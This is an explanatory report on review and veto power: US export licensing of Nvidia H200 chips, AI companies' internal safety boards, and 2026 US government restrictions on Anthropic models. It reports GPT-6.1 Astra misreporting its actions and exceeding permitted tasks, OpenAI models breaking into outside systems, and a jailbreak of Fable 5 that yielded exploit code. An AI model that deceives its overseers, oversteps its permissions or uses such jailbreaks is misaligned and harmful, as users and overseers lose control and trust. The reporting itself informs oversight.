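A review at the end also adds more time than one alongside the others. Under the formula for parallel reviews, four departments that each take 10 days on average need about 21 days. A fifth department working at the same time would add only 2 days, while an official who also takes 10 days but starts after the others have finished would add all 10.

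A department has 30 days to object, must cite a legal basis, and can be outvoted. Kessler's reported veto has none of these limits. The other departments also cannot appeal until BIS makes a decision.

One official can also act quickly. Kessler reportedly tells companies that complain about delays to call him to have a licence approved. This may help a large exporter that can reach him, but it does little for a small one. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

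The H200 applications seem to have received this faster treatment. Three people said Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. BIS says Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all sign off on the final licence conditions. Both accounts could be true if the other departments withdrew their objections or decided not to appeal.

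A department with a veto can delay or block a sale. An official who controls the last step can also decide which sales to process first, so his influence would not show up in the average processing time.

### What the delay figures cover

The figures of 38 and 76 days, which news reports often cite as evidence that processing times doubled, measure different things. The first is BIS's average for all licences in fiscal year 2023. The second comes from data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members on chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025. Such exports need a licence only if the product could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, according to the person familiar with the bureau. If that is right, these cases were probably harder than most.

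BIS's own average processing time rose by only two days in 2025, when licensing was reportedly paralysed, probably because the average leaves out unfinished applications. Bloomberg's sources said the number of licences processed fell by roughly 25% that year, while applications fell by 15%. If BIS had kept pace with new applications in 2024, this gap would have added about 4,000 cases to the backlog, which is consistent with Reuters' report of thousands of stalled applications.

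BIS as a whole, including enforcement, lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, between 2024 and early 2026. In the part that handles licences, Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Bloomberg based its count on LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews, and did not subtract new recruits from the departures.

Applications also fell, so the number per BIS employee rose by only about 5%. The loss of experience may have done more harm. Ten of the twelve most senior jobs in the licensing unit changed hands, and the director in charge of semiconductor licences left. BIS planned to add 100 people by July 2026, but most of its new money was for enforcement.

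Companies reported much longer waits in the CSIS survey, which three trade associations sent to their members between January and March 2026. Thirty-one companies gave substantive answers. Of those that answered the question on timing, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. These percentages match 15 and 6 companies out of 27.

Those 27 were not a random sample of exporters. About two-thirds of the respondents made semiconductors, nearly all were large, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Even if the sample had been random, the true share above 180 days could be anywhere from about 37% to 72%. The survey also gave each company equal weight, so one with three applications counted as much as one with three hundred.

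Companies that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. But the second group had only seven companies, and those selling to China could not separate their Chinese applications from their others. The survey is good evidence that many large chip exporters waited far longer than the official average, but it can't be used to estimate the typical delay for an export licence.

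### Four causes of delay

Disagreement between departments best explains the chip delays of late 2023, which the official responsible for those licences attributed to it at the time. It may also have delayed the first H200 approvals, given reports in February 2026 that the State Department wanted tougher conditions. It is a poor explanation for the delays to sonar exports to Latin America, which the October 2023 rules did not cover.

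Kessler's review would cause delays at the last stage and across many kinds of goods, and exporters describe both patterns. But the slowdown began before 2025, so his review and the staff losses under Trump cannot have caused all of it.

Understaffing should cause delays at the beginning of the process. Some companies in the CSIS survey reported long waits before BIS assigned a licensing officer, and others said that staff lacked technical knowledge of semiconductors. But overwork among officers would not explain why an application sat untouched after passing every earlier stage.

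The suspension in early 2025, when whole categories of applications stopped at the same time, is consistent with unsettled policy. That summer the president of the US-China Business Council said whole sectors had "no movement".

The CSIS respondents complained that applications for China were stuck awaiting guidance from BIS's leaders. Those applications could have been waiting for Kessler to review them personally or for the policy to be settled, since he is one of the people who set it. Internal records could show which, because similar cases should have moved soon after each new rule or decision if policy was the problem, and a few at a time as he reached them if it was his workload.

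Unsettled policy probably explains the longest waits for chip licences, and personal review may explain much of the delay for routine goods. The evidence for personal review is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed sources, some of whom may have disliked the changes at BIS.

### When delay helps the exporter

Commerce also decides which foreign companies to place on its Entity List, but delay there has the opposite effect. A company can usually keep buying until it is listed, so delay benefits exporters.

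In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He blamed the Commerce Department, which he said "has the pen", for the lack of restrictions (*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

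Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times and that Lutnick had stalled. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* gives the dates as May, August and 5 November. On the last occasion, Trump reportedly told officials "Let's get it done", and Lutnick then proposed to develop options. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick but did not immediately respond to the other claims.

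If these accounts are right, four agencies and the President could not get the order issued because one department did not write it. Lutnick had no formal veto, but he controlled the drafting and had no deadline. His reported reason was that tighter controls could start a trade war with China, which is a legitimate foreign policy concern even if his colleagues disagreed.

Even the policy was unclear. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should not get Nvidia chips "above H100s", yet Trump had approved the H200, the H100's more capable successor. Bessent may have used "H100s" to mean the whole generation of chips, but a licensing officer could reasonably have asked for clarification.

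The other agencies bypassed Commerce on the November rule on remote access to chips. BIS published the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### The security case for slow review

A company can lose a customer when a licence comes late, but a government can't get a chip back after it has reached a foreign military laboratory. People who put security first will therefore accept many refusals of harmless sales to avoid approving one dangerous sale. The CSIS researchers want faster decisions, but they also call rigorous review of sensitive technology "deeply necessary".

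Several H200 buyers show why reviewers might want more time. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times report on New Matrix, which BIS approved to receive the chips. The company's listed address was an empty building, the property managers had no record of the company, and two analysts suspected it was a front. Reuters separately reported that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist.

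These cases support careful review more than slow review. The H200 applications took months, and New Matrix still passed. Waiting for a senior official to open an application does not make it safer. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the buyer or improve the conditions, and the staff who know how to do that were among those leaving BIS.

Exporters argue that delay can weaken security by sending customers to foreign suppliers. In the CSIS survey, 54% said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Respondents who knew other countries' systems said most American allies finished reviews within 60 days. For AI chips, the argument is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected market in which to improve its products. Beijing's limits on H200 imports weaken this argument, because they protected Chinese chipmakers even when American licences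 were available.

### Testing the claims of influence

Nvidia had access to officials that few other applicants could match. In early 2026 Kessler sent its chief lawyer, Tim Teter, the proposed security conditions for H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. He collected the companies' edits and, at Kessler's request, presented the companies' position on a call with the reviewing agencies.

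The committee's Republican majority wrote that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. The committee's summary of the testimony shows only that they commented on a draft. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times) says it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their changes.

Nvidia lobbied for weaker terms as well. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Teter told more than a dozen officials on a January call that he had met Trump and that Trump wanted quick action. The draft would have made sellers vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. It also objected to having to identify cloud companies' customers before shipping. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with companies and change them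 in response to legitimate concerns.

Comparing the draft with the final licences would be a fair test of capture. The evidence would be strong if reviewers had dropped a condition they considered necessary because Nvidia disliked it. BIS cleared only about a quarter of the chips requested, and Alibaba, which had commented on the conditions, got 8% of what it requested. These low shares suggest that BIS was strict but don't prove it, because companies that expect cuts can ask for more than they need.

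Critics also object that BIS approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. BIS knew about Tencent, which had been on that list since January 2025. It at least had warning about Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, because the Pentagon had added them in February 2026. The Pentagon soon withdrew that version of the list and did not list the three again until June, after the approvals.

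The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says Representative Gregory Meeks has drawn attention to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before Trump approved H200 exports. The timing justifies an investigation but doesn't show that the gift changed the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also argued publicly for months that the ban helped Chinese chipmakers, and AMD received the same permission.

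The evidence of politicisation is clearer for export policy than for individual licences. In October 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth magnets, partly in response to a BIS rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. BIS may consider foreign policy, so the suspension was probably within its powers, but the rule was still as useful against evasion as it had been a few weeks earlier. The demand for matching Gulf investment may also have been political, since money spent in the United States does not make chips in Abu Dhabi harder to divert.

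Congress was still investigating in early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew from a public hearing and agreed to answer senators' questions in private on 17 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026). The proposed AI Overwatch Act would make Congress another veto player by letting it block licences for advanced chips going to countries such as China. Congress would be stricter than Commerce, since leaders of both parties were calling for tighter limits.

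## Safety boards inside AI companies

Some AI companies have their own bodies that review and approve new models before release. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up the review process for their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft noted in a later account of its AI safety policies that no regulation required this. The board also had no agency to enforce its decisions, so Microsoft could put an OpenAI model into its own products before the board had finished its review.

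### GPT-4 in India

The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the board before its first release or a later deployment, for example in a Microsoft product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft says it used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft calls the process a "review", but journalists have described the board's clearance as something the companies were supposed to get before going ahead.

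In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Farrow and Marantz found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The users did not know they were trying an unreleased model.

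Fortune (2023) had already reported in February that people in India seemed to have encountered Bing's chatbot months earlier, and Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first. Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

The confirmation establishes which model Microsoft tested, but accounts of who knew about the test seem to conflict. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that its leaders did not hear about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if Microsoft asked first and then went ahead without telling anyone. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned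 it at the meeting, which counts against him only if he already knew. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". According to AI Directory, Altman replied to the investigation in a blog post on 11 April 2026 and admitted some mistakes, such as avoiding conflict.

If the New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft exempted itself from approval, and OpenAI's directors found out by chance. CoCom's members, by contrast, declared a national interest exception when they overrode the committee.

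Microsoft defended testing on the public. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Early testers had reported problems with the chatbot. OpenAI had also reportedly warned against launching too early, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Soon after the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and wanted to escape the limits of a search engine. Because Microsoft went ahead despite warnings from both its testers and its partner, the missing clearance may have mattered less than the company's wish to launch quickly.

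### What had the board approved?

In late 2022 Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork. According to Farrow, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, she found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. The date suggests that the model was GPT-4 and the panel the joint board.

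Altman may have misled the directors, or he may have misunderstood how much the panel had approved. The paperwork could show what the panel decided but not what he believed. Either way, the directors were relying on the chief executive's summary of the panel's decision. They would have had less reason to do so if the panel had sent them its decisions directly.

A similar allegation came up in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

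Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert witness to assume this was true. The expert said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was not testifying about whether it had happened. Murati's reported testimony is about what Altman told her, and the model may still have gone through a review.

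Murati now runs a rival AI company, so her testimony calls for some caution. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), so she does not seem to have been simply hostile to him. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making company, so the verdict does not establish whether Altman misstated the lawyers' advice.

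Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness.

The alleged failures in these accounts came when somebody decided that a model did not need a review, or told others that the review was complete. Capability thresholds leave room for this because somebody has to judge whether an updated model is different enough to need a new review. None of the accounts describes a failure at the later stage, where a safety board refuses a release and an executive overrules it.

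### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and may reject the advice, so the group has no veto. The board of directors can reverse the decision, but might not do so until after the model has reached users.

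OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having a veto before release. When OpenAI created it in 2024, it had three directors and six employees, including Altman, according to TechCentral. Altman and his staff could therefore have outvoted the directors, and the committee could only make recommendations. That September, OpenAI replaced it with an independent four-person committee that excluded Altman and could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, as Fortune (2024) reported.

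Later descriptions of this power differ. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, said it could "request delays of model releases", according to Fortune (2025). If management can turn down a request, this is weaker than an authority to delay. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes the committee as having final authority over releases, which is stronger than both. Kolter also said OpenAI's agreements with California's attorney general largely confirmed the committee's existing powers, so the 2024 description is probably still the most accurate. If so, the committee can hold a release indefinitely, because the company cannot release the model until the committee is satisfied.

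Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and may attend meetings of the board that runs the business only as an observer. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the committee in September 2026 on much the same terms. If the other members have not changed since 2025, the committee now has five members, so a full vote cannot end in a tie.

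Christiano has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. On Tsebelis's account, a member with such views could make releases much harder if the committee needed every member's consent. If it decides by majority, Christiano can delay a launch only by persuading at least two other members.

At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision on whether to proceed to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Read literally, this gave the officer a veto. Before proceeding, the two had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, but they did not need the consent of either. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave an internal governance body a veto by requiring its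 approval before the general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the current rights may differ.

Whether a company can reverse a release depends on how it distributes the model. If customers use the model on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off, although it can't undo what they have already done with it. If they have downloaded a copy, the company can't take it back. Reversing a release also becomes more disruptive as customers build their own products on the model. A committee that can only reverse releases therefore has to act quickly, while one that can place a hold before launch can take more time.

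### One week to test GPT-4o

Launch dates can put pressure on reviewers even if nobody overrules them. In 2024 OpenAI compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post report. Three people familiar with the matter said the safety team felt pressed to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had sent out launch party invitations before the tests began.

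An OpenAI representative gave a more favourable account, which the Sun Journal republished. He said he had expected time to be short and had spoken to Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team started practice runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the new Safety Advisory Group that the review was coming. He said top executives fully supported the team.

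The week covers the tests but not the weeks of preparation, so it is not directly comparable with the 62 days that BIS took on average to process a licence application in 2025. A test period this short leaves no time to investigate a worrying result, change the model and test it again.

The fallback plan partly solved this problem by changing the default outcome. If a result was unclear, safety staff could ask OpenAI to launch the older version instead of asking it to cancel a launch, with a party already planned, altogether. But the plan applied only if the tests found something alarming, and rushed tests are less likely to find problems.

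### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report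 did not name them, and without names or scores, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

These faults matter more in a very capable model. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking, a habit of exceeding its permissions could have caused serious damage. The US government had examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, in what NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* describes as a voluntary review.

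OpenAI said it had chosen not to release the model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain explained the decision in public, but neither Rai nor The Free Press Journal says who made it or mentions a vote or a formal veto. Under the 2025 rules, the usual path would have been for the Safety Advisory Group to advise against release and for Altman or his delegate to agree. The Safety and Security Committee could also have insisted on a delay, or management could have dropped the plan because it expected the committee to insist, and outsiders could not have told which of these had happened.

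Altman had his own reasons to agree. OpenAI's models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had got into an Australian health database. A week before the announcement, the company had said it would pause training its top models on tasks involving external tools. Altman had also just supported calls for the industry to slow down. Releasing an agent that ignored its limits would have been hard to defend, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

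The case is good evidence that poor test results can stop a release at OpenAI, even with a launch date set and a developer conference due the next day. It provides little evidence of what would happen if the safety staff wanted to stop a release and the chief executive did not.

### Can employees block their chief executive?

An employee who reports to the chief executive can refuse to approve a model but is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because the chief executive can overrule or replace them.

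Employees can still put pressure on a company that ignores them by putting their objections in writing, resigning or going to the press. In 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees went to the press to warn of a culture of recklessness and secrecy at the company. Until shortly before then, OpenAI had a policy of cancelling the equity of former employees who criticised it, which gave employees with large shareholdings a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

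Outside directors do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs in the same way, but they do depend on the company for information. Suppose a chief executive approves one in five unsafe models, and a committee also misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of unsafe models get past both. If the committee reads only the summary the chief executive read, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure will stay close to 20%. Toner's request for the paperwork was useful because it gave her a source other than Altman.

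Adding a second veto also increases the number of safe models blocked. If the chief executive and the committee each block one safe model in ten, and their errors are again independent, together they block 19% of safe models.

### The case for one decision-maker

Companies can defend leaving the final decision to one executive on the grounds that a safety committee may be too cautious. Releasing a model involves weighing risks against benefits, and the committee sees mainly the risks. Its members get the blame if they approve a dangerous model but little credit if they approve a useful one.

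Having one decision-maker also makes it clear who is responsible. A chief executive who signs off on a release can't leave a problem to somebody else, as the UN office and the 661 Committee's members did with Iraq's inflated prices. An executive can withdraw a faulty model within hours, while a body that works by consensus might still be discussing it. Companies could keep the committee's veto and still withdraw models quickly by requiring several people to agree to a release but letting any one of them order a withdrawal.

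The argument from responsibility depends on the directors' ability to hold the chief executive to account. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. Employees and Microsoft objected, and he returned within days. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had her own complaints about Altman, but she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart.

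Firing a chief executive is so drastic that directors will rarely do it over a single release. Employees and investors are less likely to revolt over a delay to one model, so a committee that can delay a launch may have more practical influence over releases than a board that can fire the chief executive. Some proposals would instead give the decision to a licensing body outside the company, whose members would not have to worry about an employee revolt.

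## US government control of model releases in 2026

Between April and July 2026, the US government intervened three times to limit who could use new AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no law required either company to get permission for a release. In two cases, officials told the company what they wanted and it complied. In the other case, the Commerce Department sent an export control letter that took effect the same day.

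| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos and shares it with selected organisations |
| 29 April | The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House opposes wider access to Mythos |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
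| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House says its review framework is complete |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a new Super Intelligence Force |

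### The White House and Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit flaws in software, so the company kept it from the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems before attackers got similar tools. The organisations included the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

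Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported, based on an anonymous official's comments to Bloomberg, that the White House told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan.

Officials opposed the plan because they worried about security and because they believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, so new customers might leave less capacity for government users. The second reason concerns the government's interests as a customer, not the danger of the model. A committee with written security criteria would have found it hard to refuse the plan on that ground.

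Anthropic complied with the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal authority in the matter but thought Anthropic would have been unwise to test this. He also cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thought this refusal did little harm but warned that informal decisions tend to favour companies with connections.

### Executive Order 14409

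Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the design and consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

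A May draft of the executive order did not mention the Commerce Secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final order allows up to 30 days.

Under the order, those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner stage and public release. A developer could therefore give the model to the government for 30 days and to approved partners for another three months before releasing it publicly, and the review would still be within the limit.

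Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against misuse and released it to everybody on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

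At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including foreign employees in its American offices, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

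Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The order affected many more people than its terms covered. With a few days' notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for customers whose nationality it could confirm.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed letter", a notice from BIS to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS can also change licence requirements by publishing a rule for all exporters, but that takes time and warns them in advance. With a private letter, it can stop a dangerous shipment that no rule covers yet, but a competitor with a similar product can keep selling it.

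Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review. The Commerce Department could therefore impose the licence requirement alone, but the other three departments would normally have reviewed a licence application if Anthropic had submitted one.

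### A disputed security flaw

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the report revealed nothing new. Every other model the company tested could also do the exploit task, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some of Anthropic's own weaker models. If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 took away only what attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Officials may also have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else the technique could extract from a more capable model.

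The administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Kessler told the committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI considered the model's abilities dangerous and its safeguards good, or if it tested the safeguards only after the letter. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is correct because the government has not published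 CAISI's findings.

### Can BIS license access to a model?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to cover all foreigners worldwide.

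Lutnick also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that software is not exported when customers use it remotely, because they see its output but never receive the program or its source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

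An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls within weeks, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. If it doesn't, the next developer to receive such a letter would not know whether the government can lawfully impose similar controls.

### Three days to stop, eighteen to restart

Published accounts give different lengths for the episode because they measure different periods. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after the letter, which S&P Global rounds to two and a half weeks. Users got Fable 5 back the following day, so *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it a "nineteen-day shutdown". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) uses a figure closer to the 14 days before the first partial approval. Lutnick's first two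 letters are dated two weeks apart, though Mayer Brown puts only one week between them.

The government stopped the models three days after their release and took six times as long to let them return. Fable 5 was available for about three of its first 22 days.

Lutnick seems to have had the formal authority to impose and remove the licence requirement alone, and he did both by letter, so the number of agencies involved probably does not explain the delay. He could stop the models without giving details of the risk, but Anthropic then had to persuade him that it had dealt with that risk. Because his first letter had changed the default from release to refusal, the models stayed off until he agreed.

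Anthropic used some of the 18 days to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests during routine coding more often than before. The two sides talked every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. They reached agreement quickly by the standards of export licensing.

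The administration and Anthropic might have reached the same agreement without a shutdown if officials had given the company a few days to respond first. But if the administration is right that Anthropic had dismissed the warning, the letter may have made the company act.

Making stopping easier than restarting can be sensible, because a model that helps criminals does damage every day, whereas a company can switch a harmless model back on. But the shutdown also caused problems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that security and technology companies complained about losing the models without notice. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said that the ban also applied to people defending computer networks in allied countries. The letter apparently had no expiry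 date, so Commerce had no deadline for confirming its suspicion or dropping it.

Mythos 5 became available again first, on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people who had been given access to Fable 5.

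Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The German broadcaster DW reported that he could reimpose them if the company broke those commitments.

S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, while Anthropic describes the controls as lifted. The formal licence requirement ended for both models, but informal approval continued. Anthropic said on the same day that it was still coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5.

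### GPT-5.6 and its two-week preview

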